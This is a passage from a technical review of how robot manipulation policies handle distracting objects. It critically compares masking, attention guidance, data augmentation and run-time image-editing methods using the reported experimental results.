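Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues also tested misplaced beacons in a simple simulated task. A beacon on a neighbouring object, or one that reported only half of the target's position, helped less than a correct beacon but more than none. Beacons on random objects and very noisy readings both made the policy perform worse than it did with no beacons. Partial information therefore helps as long as it still correlates with the relevant object.

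CIVIL, by Dai and colleagues, comes from the same laboratory. Teachers attach printed markers and name the relevant objects aloud while demonstrating. A segmentation model finds these objects, and the system blacks out everything outside their bounding boxes. An encoder f learns from these masked images y′, with some of its features trained to match the markers' positions. A second encoder c then learns from the full images y to produce the same features, by minimising

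‖f(x, y′) − c(x, y)‖²

Only c runs on the robot, so it needs neither markers nor a detector. However, the second step can reintroduce the original ambiguity. The full image includes the bowl that was missing from the masked image, so c can again infer the cup's features from the bowl if the two always stand together. Play data with the bowl away from the cup would prevent this, as in RECON.

In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a block that was always on the left or right of the table in the demonstrations. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded with the block in the middle, while every alternative succeeded less than 20% of the time. But CIVIL also had play data from randomly arranged scenes, with the block's position labelled. Some of these scenes probably had the block in the middle, in which case CIVIL's encoder had already been trained on that position, though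 its policy had not.

Dai and colleagues tested policies on a real arm in four tasks where an irrelevant object accompanied the relevant one during training but not during testing. CIVIL did best in all four. A baseline derived from GROOT succeeded less than 15% of the time, partly because its detector often lost the object when the gripper touched it. This is weak evidence against GROOT itself, since the baseline used colour images instead of point clouds and received features of the whole image.

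Ten people then taught a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, they gave about 11 plain demonstrations on average, or 9 when they also used markers and speech. Dai and colleagues pooled the data and trained CIVIL and a plain imitation policy on samples that each represented seven minutes of teaching. CIVIL succeeded in more than 77% of the test scenes and plain imitation in about 40%, with 27 rollouts each over three training runs. Eight of the ten participants had worked with robots before, so complete beginners might find the markers harder to use.

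CIVIL moves the risk of detection errors from deployment to training. A person can check the boxes before the robot does anything, but the policy learns any mistakes they miss.

### Guiding attention without removing pixels

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedVLA*, leave the image intact and train part of π0's attention to concentrate on the relevant object. They add a branch to the network that produces the actions and assign some of its attention heads to this job. If m is the share of these heads' attention that falls inside the object's outline, training adds a penalty proportional to

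−log m

Raising the share from 25% to 50% lowers the penalty as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Other heads learn to recognise the task's current stage or use depth features, and the remaining heads have no such guidance. The method resembles the attention supervision that Chavan and colleagues used for ACT.

Qwen3-VL identifies the relevant object in each stage of a demonstration, SAM 2 tracks its outline, and a person checks the result. No correction was needed in 92% of episodes. Labelling 50 episodes took about 4 minutes, compared with 43.5 minutes by hand. The robot doesn't need the outlines when it runs.

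Jia and colleagues tested the full method on six real tasks, with 20 trials per task in each condition.

| Policy | Original conditions | Distractors added | New lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 55.8% | 44.2% | 57.5% |
| GuidedVLA | 75.8% | 67.5% | 79.2% |

GuidedVLA does much better than the base policy with distractors present, but most of that advantage remains without them. Adding distractors lowers the base policy's score by 11.6 points and GuidedVLA's by 8.3, and 120 trials per cell are too few to establish a difference that small. The method clearly improves the policy in general, but it is less certain that it specifically protects against clutter. The trials also don't separate the effect of the object heads from that of the other heads.

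The results in simulation were similar. On LIBERO-Plus, the object heads alone raised success from 69.6% to 77.4% in the layout category, which mixes added objects with moved targets. They helped more when the camera moved, raising success from 62.3% to 71.7%.

In another analysis, success under layout changes rose from 61.3% to 74.6% as the share of attention on the object and gripper increased from 25% to 100%. Jia and colleagues take this as evidence that better focus improves performance. But ordinary π0 has a share of only 26.5% and still succeeds 69.6% of the time. The lower success rate at 25% must therefore have some other cause as well, perhaps the way the team weakened the guided heads.

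*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes another way to guide a policy without deleting the scene. A frozen vision-language model compares every image patch with the target's name and produces a heatmap of where the target probably is. The policy receives this heatmap, a description of the skill, and features of the whole image. If the name is wrong, the heatmap points to the wrong place, and the robot may perform the right movement there. For longer jobs, a planner issues a series of commands, such as "pick up the carrot" and then "place it on the plate", and the heatmap changes with each one.

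### What a discarded object can cost

Removing irrelevant objects prevents a policy from grasping them by mistake, but also from steering around them. Let M be the step that deletes everything except the task objects. If two scenes o₁ and o₂ differ only in a tall box between the gripper and the target, then M(o₁) = M(o₂), and with the arm in the same state

π(M(o₁)) = π(M(o₂))

The policy has to respond to both scenes in the same way, so it either takes the direct route and hits the box or makes a detour even when the way is clear.

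Adding demonstrations with obstacles doesn't help, because the mask hides the obstacle that caused each detour. Suppose the operator passes 10 cm to the left of the direct route in the 30% of demonstrations that contain a box. A policy trained to minimize squared error would learn the average, a 3 cm detour in every scene, which may still hit the box. A policy such as π0 can reproduce both routes instead of averaging them, but the masked image doesn't show which one the current scene requires.

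Collisions were among the reasons that policies failed to reach the target in the cluttered scenes of Rasouli and colleagues, even though those policies received the full image. Vo and colleagues report success but not collisions, so OBEYED-VLA's 79.2% success rate with seven distractors doesn't show how many other items the arm knocked over. They name obstacle avoidance as future work and suggest that depth could support it. The system would then have to keep the depth of the other objects, which it currently deletes.

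GROOT and keypoint policies also lack information about obstacles. RECON and CIVIL process the full image when the robot runs, but CIVIL trains its encoder to reproduce features that omit obstacles. RECON's features can still include an obstacle if the demonstrations show that it affects the action. GuidedVLA keeps the most information because its unsupervised heads can attend to anything, but it would still need demonstrations of steering around objects.

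Masking can also remove context that the policy needs. In one of Dai and colleagues' simulated tasks, the robot has to open a drawer if a light is on and move a sliding door if it is off. The teacher mentions the light, so CIVIL keeps it in the masked image. A mask that kept only the drawer and the door would make the two situations look identical. If each situation occurred half the time, any policy using that mask would choose correctly in at most half of its attempts on average.

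An object can also become relevant partway through a task. GROOT's user can mark every object the task involves, but has to know them in advance. OBEYED-VLA selects objects in the fixed camera's image only once, at the start, from the wording of the instruction. If the instruction is to put the ketchup in the bin and the bin has a lid on it, the lid may be missing from the policy's input, even though the robot has to remove it first. Vo and colleagues tested OBEYED-VLA only on short tasks and leave longer ones to future work. GuidedVLA's training outlines change with each stage, which suits tasks whose stages are known beforehand but not tasks with unexpected obstacles such as the lid.

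## Tests of more varied training data

The main alternative to masks, slots and keypoints is to vary the training data. The policy still receives the whole image, including any distractors, but the irrelevant parts of the scene vary enough that they no longer predict the action. Engineers can create this variation by recording in more places, moving objects between demonstrations or editing the images afterwards.

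### How varied are the large datasets?

Xing and colleagues measured the variety of 27 sub-datasets from Open X-Embodiment that developers often use for training. Two pretrained networks turned the first image of each episode into a feature vector of length 1. The diversity of a sub-dataset is

1 / average of exp(−t‖a − b‖²)

where a and b are the vectors of two randomly chosen images, and t sets how close two vectors must be to count as similar. If all the images are identical, diversity is 1. Every sub-dataset scored far below common collections of photographs. Even DROID, which its makers designed for variety, was several orders of magnitude lower.

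The formula exaggerates such gaps. With t set to 20, as Xing and colleagues do, a dataset scores about 22,000 if every pair of images has a squared distance of 0.5, and about 485 million if every pair has a squared distance of 1. The ranking of the datasets is therefore more informative than the size of the differences between their scores.

The sub-datasets also form separate clusters, whereas collections of photographs overlap. A policy can therefore often use the scenery to identify which laboratory recorded a scene, and so the likely tasks. In one SIMPLER test, Xing and colleagues instructed three policies trained on this data to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently moved to pick up a Coke can, a task that occurs only in a different sub-dataset from the spoon task.

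### Swapping viewpoints and positions in LIBERO

Xing and colleagues built small datasets from LIBERO to test whether the structure of the data causes such errors. The robot always had to put a bowl on a red plate, but the bowl started in one of ten places. Each task had 200 demonstrations. One half of the data paired some of the starting places with one range of camera angles, and the other half paired the remaining places with another range. In the test, the camera viewed each bowl position from the other half's angles.

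The team trained a small policy without language input (Diffusion Policy), a small VLA (MiniVLA) and π0. People scored videos of each attempt: 1 if the robot followed the behaviour associated with the viewpoint in training, 0.5 if its behaviour was unclear, and 0 if it tried to do the right task. The average score is the degree of shortcut learning.

All three models initially relied entirely on the viewpoint and never succeeded in the swapped tests. Widening each range of angles, or moving the two ranges closer together, led to some successes for all three. The shortcut score fell before the success rate rose, so the policies stopped doing the wrong task before they could do the right one. Using more bowl positions per half also helped the two models that receive instructions, but not Diffusion Policy.

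The experiment doesn't fully separate variety from closeness to the test. Suppose the two ranges of viewing angles centre on 20° and 60°, and the test shows, from 20°, a bowl position that appeared in training only in the 60° range. Widening both ranges from 5° to 15° either side brings the nearest training view of that position from 35° away to 25° away. The policy may succeed because the test view is closer to its training views. The team also chose the angles to find the region where behaviour changes, so the curves don't show how often ordinary datasets fall on the side where the policy fails.

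Added variety made things worse in one case, when the team increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, and MiniVLA's success in the swapped test dropped to zero. With two viewpoints, each shared by five tasks, knowing the viewpoint gives 1 bit of information about the task, and the index of dependence from Xing and colleagues' theory is 0.46. The index rises to 1 with one viewpoint per task, because the viewpoint then identifies the task completely. Ten viewpoints are useful only if each task appears from several of them.

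### A third object as a bridge

The physical experiment used a small arm, two cameras and two bags. In 20 demonstrations recorded by the left camera, the robot put a tissue bag on a plate. In another 20, recorded by the right camera, it moved a snack bag. Both bags were on the table in every demonstration. After fine-tuning π0 on these demonstrations, the team tested each instruction with the other camera's view.

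| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| One camera per instruction | 0.6 | 20% |
| Added images generated from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |
| Added demonstrations of a third object from both cameras | 0 | 75% |

The original policy often took the wrong bag because it followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction. Each of the two swapped pairings had ten trials, so the success rates of 20%, 55% and 75% correspond to 4, 11 and 15 successes in 20. The Wilson intervals are 8 to 42%, 34 to 74% and 53 to 89%, so the third object clearly helped, but the evidence for the generated images is less certain. No control added the same number of demonstrations without mixing the cameras.

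The demonstrations with the third object never showed either bag from its missing viewpoint. The shortcut disappeared even though the index falls only from 1 to 0.4, if all four combinations of object and camera are equally common. It seems the dependence doesn't have to vanish, as long as the viewpoint alone no longer determines what to do.

*LangForce* (2026) reports similar evidence from larger datasets. A model that never receives the instruction succeeds in 86.0 to 99.6% of attempts on three LIBERO task sets, where each scene has only one task. On a fourth set, where the same scene is used for several tasks, it succeeds in 9.8%, compared with 97.4% for the full model. On two large collections of real robot data, the model without instructions reaches a training loss comparable to the full model's. Using the instruction would therefore do little to lower the full model's imitation loss,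 though this doesn't prove that the full model ignores language.

### From viewpoints to distractors

In the bag experiment, the bag that the instruction doesn't name is a distractor. The experiment shows that varied pairings can prevent target confusion when the training data tie each object to a particular setting. It provides little evidence about look-alikes that were absent from training, because the problem then is a lack of examples rather than a correlation that varied pairings could break.

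Distractors may need less variety in training data than viewpoints do, because a policy can usually ignore a stray mug but has to take the viewpoint into account. Moving the camera changes where the cup appears in the image, and the policy must adjust for that to send the gripper to the right place. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) found that more varied training images improved success with new viewpoints, lighting and distractors, but that viewpoints appeared to need the most variety.

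Xing and colleagues' last experiment is closer to ordinary clutter. They recorded a banana only from the left camera on a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon only from the right camera on a bare table. They then used software to cut out the banana, fill the hole, paste the watermelon there and add the banana elsewhere as a distractor. They did the reverse in the watermelon scenes. In the test, both fruits were on the table and the instruction named the one not originally recorded in that setting. Editing lowered π0's shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm. The score also fell in SIMPLER, where the unedited data had produced the shortcut every time.

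Xing and colleagues don't report success rates for this experiment, so the policy may have chosen the right fruit without picking it up. Because the edit keeps the recorded movement, the edit works only if the robot can grip both objects in the same way.

### Generated backgrounds

Image editing of this kind became common in robotics with GenAug and ROSIE, two systems from 2023 that alter recorded images but keep the actions. According to *RoboAug* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GenAug was the first to use text prompts to generate new backgrounds while keeping the robot's pose fixed. Later systems added generated distractors, new camera views and other robots.

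In RoboAug, a person draws boxes around the robot and the task's objects in one image per task, which takes about a minute. A detector proposes boxes in the other recordings, DINOv2 picks the ones that match the marked objects, and SAM 2 tracks the objects' outlines. An image generator produces a new tabletop, and the system pastes the original robot and objects onto it. The team trained ACT on 50 real and 250 generated demonstrations per task, then tested it with ten distractors on the table. Each figure below comes from 100 rollouts over five tasks.

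| Training data for ACT | UR-5e arm | AgileX robot |
|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 22% | 16% |
| With GenAug | 42% | 31% |
| With RoboAug | 57% | 51% |

RoboAug generates wood, stone and composite surfaces, but no distractors. Training on these surfaces also makes policies more robust to new objects, which suggests that part of the damage from clutter comes from the scene looking unfamiliar. The results with plain panels in the mirror experiments suggested the same.

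Some of RoboAug's gain comes from changes to the model and its training rather than from data. It adds an attention layer and a training loss that makes the features of the same object more similar across images. On two tasks with new backgrounds, lighting and distractors all at once, success was 15% with neither the loss nor generated backgrounds, 33% with the loss alone, 55% with the backgrounds alone and 68% with both. Each figure comes from only 40 rollouts, but the generated backgrounds seem to account for most of the gain.

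Too much generated data can make a policy worse. On one bowl-stacking task, success was highest with about five generated demonstrations per real one and fell sharply beyond fifteen. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity and to images that are too far from the original task. Dilution may also contribute, since at fifteen to one only one training image in sixteen is real. *X-Imitator* (2026) describes a similar effect in policies trained on randomised clutter, which did worse in clean scenes because their training data included hardly any.

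### Does the background have to look real?

*Augmentron* (Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues, 2026) tested augmentation on π0.5, fine-tuned with 1,793 real demonstrations of folding a towel, putting a flower in a vase and setting a cup on its saucer. The system generates a scene once and renders it from each camera's recorded position, so the fixed and wrist cameras show the same new surroundings. Each cell in the table gives success over 150 rollouts.

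| Training data | Original scene | New distractors | Steel tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 66.7% | 18.0% | 50.7% |
| Half real, half Augmentron | 76.7% | 45.3% | 67.3% |
| Real plus two Augmentron copies, longer training | 71.3% | 66.0% | 60.7% |
| Real plus one RoboEngine copy, longer training | 57.3% | 53.3% | 41.3% |
| Real plus one noise copy, longer training | 68.7% | 52.0% | 48.0% |

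The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because the amount of data and the length of training are the same. Replacing half of the real demonstrations with altered ones raised success among distractors by 27 percentage points, and extra data can't explain the gain. However, each recipe was trained only once per task, so the results could differ by chance.

Policies trained with RoboEngine, another generator of backgrounds, do about as well among distractors as those trained on the "noise copy", which applies one of five simple corruptions to everything except the robot and the task's objects. For many purposes, an unpredictable background apparently matters more than a realistic one. In the precise vase task, however, the policy trained with noise succeeded in 6% of attempts among distractors, compared with 44% for the Augmentron mixture. Augmentron also had twice as many altered demonstrations,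 which may account for part of that difference.

### When the target changes too

Randomising the background can't prepare a policy for changes in the target itself. Hattori, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning*, vary both, but in different ways. Their method, DRAIL, has four steps:

1. A person marks the relevant region in the first image of each demonstration, for example the tomatoes and the inside of their pot. Software carries the outline, M, through the remaining images.
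2. A hand-designed edit, p_rel, changes the relevant region in ways that shouldn't affect the action. For the tomatoes, it changes red to orange or yellow-green.
3. A second edit, p_irr, overlays complex fractal patterns on everything else.
4. The system joins the two regions and trains the policy on the result with the recorded action.

For an image o, the new image is

õ = p_rel(o ⊙ M) + p_irr(o ⊙ (1 − M))

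where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and the plus sign joins the two regions.

The tomato and carrot policies were each trained on 40 demonstrations. The tomato test used orange or yellow tomatoes, the carrot test had an extra carrot in the pot, and both added irrelevant objects to the background. In the lettuce task, the robot had to position its gripper at the base of the most damaged leaf on lettuces not in the training data.

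| Training images | Tomato test | Carrot test | Lettuce alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 6 of 15 |
| Background randomised | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 6 of 15 |
| Relevant region altered | 16 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 15 |
| Both | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 11 of 15 |

In the original tomato and carrot scenes, every version succeeded in at least 18 of 20 attempts. Randomising the background alone did not help in the tomato test, because the policy had only seen red tomatoes. In the carrot test, the edit pasted extra leaves into the pot. This gave the policy examples of leaves to ignore, like the pasted distractors that helped ACT choose among look-alikes. Adding background randomisation to this edit raised successes from 7 to 19.

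However, the tests closely match the edits to the training data. The designers changed the tomatoes' colour and added carrot leaves in both training and testing. The results show that training for an anticipated change works very well, but they don't show that the policy can cope with changes nobody anticipated. The result for lettuce, which varied naturally, is less impressive, and with 15 trials the difference between 6 and 11 could be due to chance. Hattori and colleagues leave designing these edits automatically to future work.

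### Moving real objects

Policies can't learn detours from edited images, so Kabir and colleagues change the physical scene instead. In their system, WorldAug, a person demonstrates and checks a task once. One robot then repeats it with a motion planner, while a second robot adds and moves distractors between episodes. The planner calculates a new path around the objects each time, so the recorded movements include detours where needed.

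The researchers used eight initial demonstrations, one per target object, to produce 480 more automatically. They fine-tuned π0.5 on different training sets and tested it in 24 rollouts per condition, with targets placed across the whole table.

| Training data for π0.5 | No distractors | Eleven distractors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 manual demonstrations | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 184 automatic, target moved, no distractors | 45.8% | Not tested |
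| 480 automatic, target moved, distractors added and moved | 95.8% | 66.7% |

The larger sets differ from the smaller ones in both size and variety, so the gains can't be credited to variety alone. A set of 480 demonstrations without distractors would help separate the effects of size and variety. Even the best policy lost 29 points in full clutter.

*Improving Robotic Manipulation Robustness via NICE Scene Surgery* (2025) compares training data varied by editing with data varied physically. The researchers fine-tuned π0 on scenes with eight distractors and on versions of those scenes with edited distractors. They tested the policies from all their training sets in a total of 864 physical trials. The edits helped most in crowded scenes, but a fully recorded dataset, which also varied how the targets were arranged, produced more robust grasping.

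### How many scenes are enough?

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) set out to measure how performance in new places grows with training variety. If Y is the shortfall from a perfect score and X the number of training environments, the results roughly follow

Y = βX^α

with a negative α. With environments and objects held fixed, the number of demonstrations showed no such clear relationship. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) gives figures from the water-pouring task, where the score in new environments rose from 0.14 with one training environment to 0.74 with sixteen.

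Other teams found slower gains. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) trains a VLA by trial and error in generated scenes. *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026) trains ACT to control a prosthetic hand. The last column below assumes that the power law holds between the first and last figures.

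| Source | Training variety | Score in unseen conditions | Shortfall removed by each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Data Scaling Laws* | 1 to 16 environments | 14% to 74% | 26% |
| *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning* | 2 to 8 rooms | 44.2% to 57.4% | 13% |
| *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning* | 1 to 50 scenes | 53.2% to 77.9% | 12% |
| *Invariance Co-training* | 100 to 10,000 environments | 27% to 43% (new viewpoints) | 4% |

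If these trends continued, halving the remaining shortfall would take about five times as many environments at the fastest of these rates, and about 37 times as many scenes in the generated worlds. The returns diminish, though the tasks differ too much for a fair ranking. In the prosthetic study, going from 75 to 100 training objects brought no gain. Variety can also reduce performance in familiar scenes. In the generated worlds, success in the training scenes fell from 94.3% with one scene to 80.5% with fifty, because the amount of computation stayed the same.

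These curves measure performance in new rooms or from new viewpoints, which differ from the training scenes in much more than their clutter. *Choose What to Manipulate* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of distractors, using unseen, cluttered environments with several objects similar to the target. Performance rose with the number of object classes in training and then levelled off, with success reaching about 85%. But the policy also receives a box drawn around the target, so it didn't need varied training data to learn which object to choose.

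Without such a box, adding more demonstrations does little to help a policy choose the right object. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) increased the training data for picking one of several randomly placed objects from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations. SmolVLA, a small VLA, did not improve meaningfully, and π0.5 improved only slightly. By contrast, varying the number of cubes on the table during training restored most of the success that ACT had lost in Chen and colleagues' experiments, although the test table held only the target.

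### What variety saves and what it costs

A policy trained on varied data needs no detector while it runs, so it avoids the delay of OBEYED-VLA's 0.78-second selection step and can't fail because a detector loses the target halfway through a grasp. Its input images still show obstacles, but it learns to avoid them only if the demonstrations include detours.

Most image editing still depends on a mask, so someone has to decide what is relevant. As with CIVIL, the policy learns from any errors in the masks. On two RoboAug tasks, success was 55% with masks from a detector alone, 68% with RoboAug's masks and 75% with hand-made masks. Physical variation needs no mask for training, because the demonstrator's behaviour shows which objects to leave alone.

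The methods vary widely in the computing time and human work they need. RoboAug takes about 0.2 hours on a data-centre graphics card to process a demonstration of 200 images, or around 50 hours for the 250 demonstrations it adds per task. On a machine with eight such cards, Augmentron processes four camera views in slightly less time than the recordings last, while RoboEngine takes about 16 times as long as the recordings. WorldAug needs about eight minutes of human work instead of an estimated 488, but it also needs a second robot and objects that this robot can grasp reliably.

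Extra data have so far narrowed the gap but not closed it. After fine-tuning π0 in clutter brought modest gains, Rasouli and colleagues doubted that more data alone would suffice. Distractors that share the target's colour remain the hardest, and random variation produces few scenes that isolate this problem. Kabir and colleagues suggest using the policy's failures to decide which scenes to record next, with a fixed budget and new layouts for the test.

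## Tests of corrections made while the robot is running

Retraining on more varied data is expensive for a policy with billions of parameters, and it may have to be repeated for a new kitchen. Several teams therefore leave the trained network unchanged and instead correct the image it receives, the way it chooses an action, or the scene itself. GROOT and OBEYED-VLA also filter the image, but their policies learned from filtered input. Most of the policies in this section learned from ordinary camera images, so a corrected image has to look like an ordinary one.

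### Painting out only what the policy reacts to

Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, introduced this approach to distractors with a system called BYOVLA ("Bring Your Own VLA"). It edits the camera image in three steps:

1. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, receives the first image and the instruction and lists the objects and background areas that the task doesn't involve. A segmentation model outlines them.
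2. The system blurs one listed object at a time and measures how much the policy's predicted movement changes.
3. If the change exceeds a threshold, image-editing software paints the object out and fills the gap with plausible background. Otherwise the object stays in the image.

The measure in step 2 is the average of

‖m − m̃‖

where m is the gripper displacement that the policy predicts from the original image and m̃ the one it predicts from the blurred image. The threshold for objects is 2 mm. If blurring a towel changes the predicted displacement by 3 mm and blurring a knife changes it by 1 mm, the system removes the towel and leaves the knife. For background areas, it adds noise instead of blur and changes the area's colour until the policy no longer reacts to it.

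Hancock and colleagues tested BYOVLA on a physical arm in a toy kitchen, with distractors that didn't obstruct the robot's path. Without distractors, Octo put a carrot on a plate in 67% of 30 attempts. Adding an orange, a towel, a knife, a cup and a donut lowered its success rate by 40 percentage points, to about 27%, and BYOVLA restored the original rate. Painting out every irrelevant object, whether or not the policy reacted to it, did not restore it. Hancock and colleagues suggest that Octo's training scenes contained similar objects, so a heavily edited, empty scene differed more from its training data than a cluttered one. ACT's performance also collapsed when Chen and colleagues removed six familiar cubes.

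The evidence for selective removal is weaker with OpenVLA. Distractors lowered its success rate from 100% to 60%, and painting out either all or only some of them raised it by 20 to 25 points. With 15 attempts per condition, that gain could be due to chance. GPT-4o often failed to detect the pan lids on the stove, so some distractors remained in the image.

Octo's most common errors were closing the gripper too early and missing the carrot. The carrot's position varied by only 1 to 3 cm between attempts, less than the width of the open gripper. Objects that are merely visible can therefore make a movement inaccurate without drawing the robot toward the wrong target.

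### Checking the target before erasing anything

Concept-Gated Visual Distillation, introduced in *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026), paints out every distractor it finds, without a sensitivity test. It is designed mainly to avoid erasing the target by mistake. If the instruction is "put spoon on towel", the system lists the spoon and the towel, which must stay visible along with the robot. A separate list names likely clutter, such as spatulas, forks and knives. SAM 3, the successor to SAM 2, then searches the first image for everything on both lists.

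SAM 3 handles each name separately, so it may outline a spatula when the prompt is "spoon". For each region that might be the spoon, the system therefore computes

g = s − d

where s is SAM 3's confidence that the region is a spoon, and d is its highest confidence that an overlapping region is one of the listed distractors. It keeps the candidate with the highest value of (1 + g)s. In the paper's example, a spatula scores 0.6 as a spoon and 0.9 as a spatula, so g is −0.3 and the final score is 0.42. A real spoon that scores 0.8 as a spoon and 0.3 as a spatula would get 1.2.

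The system then removes the distractors' regions from the image, except where they come close to the spoon or the towel. An image-filling network called LaMa fills in the missing background once, at the start. In later frames, the system blends this stored background into the live image and pastes the robot arm on top, so the arm stays visible when it passes over an erased fork.

Song and colleagues tested the method in SIMPLER with π0 and GR00T, running 200 attempts per condition with up to 18 distractors. In the spoon task with 18 look-alikes, it raised π0's success rate from 43.0% (Wilson interval 36 to 50%) to 77.5% (71 to 83%). The intervals don't overlap, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage grew with the number of look-alikes.

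When the task was to put a carrot on a plate, the method consistently made the policies worse. Without it, the policies did slightly better with a moderate number of distractors than with none. Song and colleagues suggest that moderate clutter resembles the policies' training scenes, and that painting it out removes useful context or leaves visible traces. For this reason, they list clutter unlike the target as a limitation of their method.

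The results are erratic when there are only a few distractors. In another test, the distractors were the same kind of object as the target but differed in properties such as colour. The table gives π0's success rates for two wordings of the instruction.

| Distractors | "Green spoon", π0 alone | "Green spoon", painted out | "Spoon with green handle", π0 alone | "Spoon with green handle", painted out |
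|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| 1 | 80% | 78% | 74% | 69% |
| 2 | 73% | 87% | 69% | 77% |
| 3 | 68% | 75% | 64% | 74% |
| 4 | 75% | 87% | 57% | 73% |

With no distractors, there is nothing to paint out, so the differences of 4 and 2 points in success rate roughly indicate the noise. The losses of 2 and 5 points with one distractor are similarly small. But with the longer instruction, success after painting fell from 87% with no distractors to 69% with one, then rose to 77% with two. With 200 attempts, differences of up to 8 points between two conditions are within the usual range of chance, so the 18-point drop needs another explanation. The particular distractor may matter more than the number of distractors. If SAM 3 mistakes the only other spoon for the target, the system may erase the real target.

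How realistically the gaps are filled also matters. With 18 look-alikes, using a flat average colour instead of realistic background lowered success from 77.5% to 56.5%. A blank patch can evidently disturb a policy too, as the plain panels did in the mirror experiments. Success was 65.0% without the check on the target and 73.0% without the step that keeps the arm visible.

### Comparing actions with and without the target

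Policy Contrastive Decoding changes how the policy chooses its action. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, paint out the target instead of the distractors and compare the policy's responses to the two images. An action that becomes much less likely when the target disappears probably depends on the target, so the method favours it. The new probability of an action a is

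π*(a) = (1/C) π(a | o) [π(a | o) / π(a | ô)]^α

Here o is the original image, ô is the image without the target, α sets the strength of the correction, and C makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a policy should pick up a can on the left but gives only 40% probability to moving left, and 60% to moving right toward a bottle. With the can painted out, the probabilities are 10% and 90%. For α = 1, the formula gives

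left: 0.4 × (0.4/0.1) = 1.6

right: 0.6 × (0.6/0.9) = 0.4

Dividing by the sum gives 80% for the can and 20% for the bottle. With α = 0.2, the setting that worked best for π0, the can gets 49% and the bottle 51%, so the correction is much weaker.

π0 outputs actions rather than probabilities. The team therefore samples 24 actions for each image and estimates the probabilities from how closely the samples cluster. A detector or a person marks the target in the first image, and SAM 2 tracks it so that the system can paint it out of every later frame.

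Over nine SIMPLER tasks with 300 attempts each, the method raised π0's average success rate from 63.9% to 69.6%, a gain of 5.7 percentage points, or 8.9% in relative terms. OpenVLA's average rose from 16.8% to 25.3%, a gain of 8.5 points, or 50.6% in relative terms. The relative gains differ much more than the absolute gains because OpenVLA started from a lower success rate.

On a physical arm, π0's success rate rose by 108% in relative terms over six tasks with 20 attempts each. If this figure compares average rates, as the simulated one does, π0 alone must have succeeded in less than half of its attempts. In the cube-stacking task, it went from one success in 20 attempts to two. The team had fine-tuned π0 on only ten demonstrations per task, which left a lot of room for improvement.

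These averages measure general performance more than resistance to clutter. In a separate test of picking up a Coke can, OpenVLA's score fell from 25 in the original scene to 14 with many distractors, while the corrected version's score fell from 40 to 36. The correction reduced the loss from 11 points to 4, but 15 points of its 22-point advantage in the cluttered scene were already present in the original scene.

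If the detector finds no target, the two images are identical, the ratio in the formula is 1, and the policy acts as it would without the correction. Erasing only part of the target weakens the correction. When the team left 60% of the can's pixels in place, OpenVLA scored 27, barely above its original 25. Marking the wrong object would be worse, because the formula would favour actions that depend on a distractor.

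### Guidance that needs some training

Zhou, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TAG*, apply a similar comparison inside the process that turns noise into an action. At each step, the policy computes one direction, v₁, from the camera image and another, v₀, from an image without the target. The guided direction is

v = v₀ + w(v₁ − v₀)

With w = 1, the result is the ordinary prediction, v₁. Large values of w exaggerate the movement. If v₀ is 2 and v₁ is 6 along some axis, w = 1.25 gives 7 and w = 3 gives 14. On LIBERO, average success fell from 97.45% with w = 1.25 to 90.95% with w = 3 and 51.65% with w = 15.

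TAG keeps the policy's design but changes its training. During fine-tuning, the team erases the target from a tenth of the images so that the policy learns how to respond when the target is missing. When Wu and colleagues tried this kind of guidance on π0 without such training, its average success rate fell from 63.9% to 62.7%.

Training also accounts for most of TAG's small gain on LIBERO. Ordinary π0.5 succeeds in 95.2% of attempts there, and the version trained with erased targets reaches 97.05% without guidance (w = 1). Guidance adds at most another 0.4 points.

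The gains are larger on VLABench, where the robot must select a particular playing card, mahjong tile or other item from a cluttered scene. TAG raised average success from 29.4% to 55.4% for π0.5 and from 26.2% to 39.4% for π0. The averages for π0.5 are more trustworthy than its results on single tasks, which differ between two of the paper's tables. For example, the success rate for the same card-picking condition is 53% in one table and 78% in the other. A VLABench test with w = 1 would show how much of the gain comes from guidance.

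On LIBERO-Plus, TAG's better version raised π0.5's overall score from 81.4% to 87.2%, but the score in the layout category, which includes added objects, rose only from 85.5% to 87.0%. The method helped much more with camera changes and image noise.

TAG uses either a fixed background or a plain black image for comparison. Erasing the target from every frame instead cut success on LIBERO's long tasks from 97.0% to about 14%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to visual flaws that change from frame to frame. Policy Contrastive Decoding also erases the target from every frame but improved π0, so such flaws don't always cause such a large drop.

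### Simplifying the scene

*LENS* (Liao, Holladay and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea of removing irrelevant objects to several kinds of robot controller. It uses GPT-4o to identify the objects that matter from the task and a description of the scene. For a conventional planner, LENS then simplifies the list of objects that the planner can move. For π0.5, it paints irrelevant objects out of the camera image but leaves them on the table.

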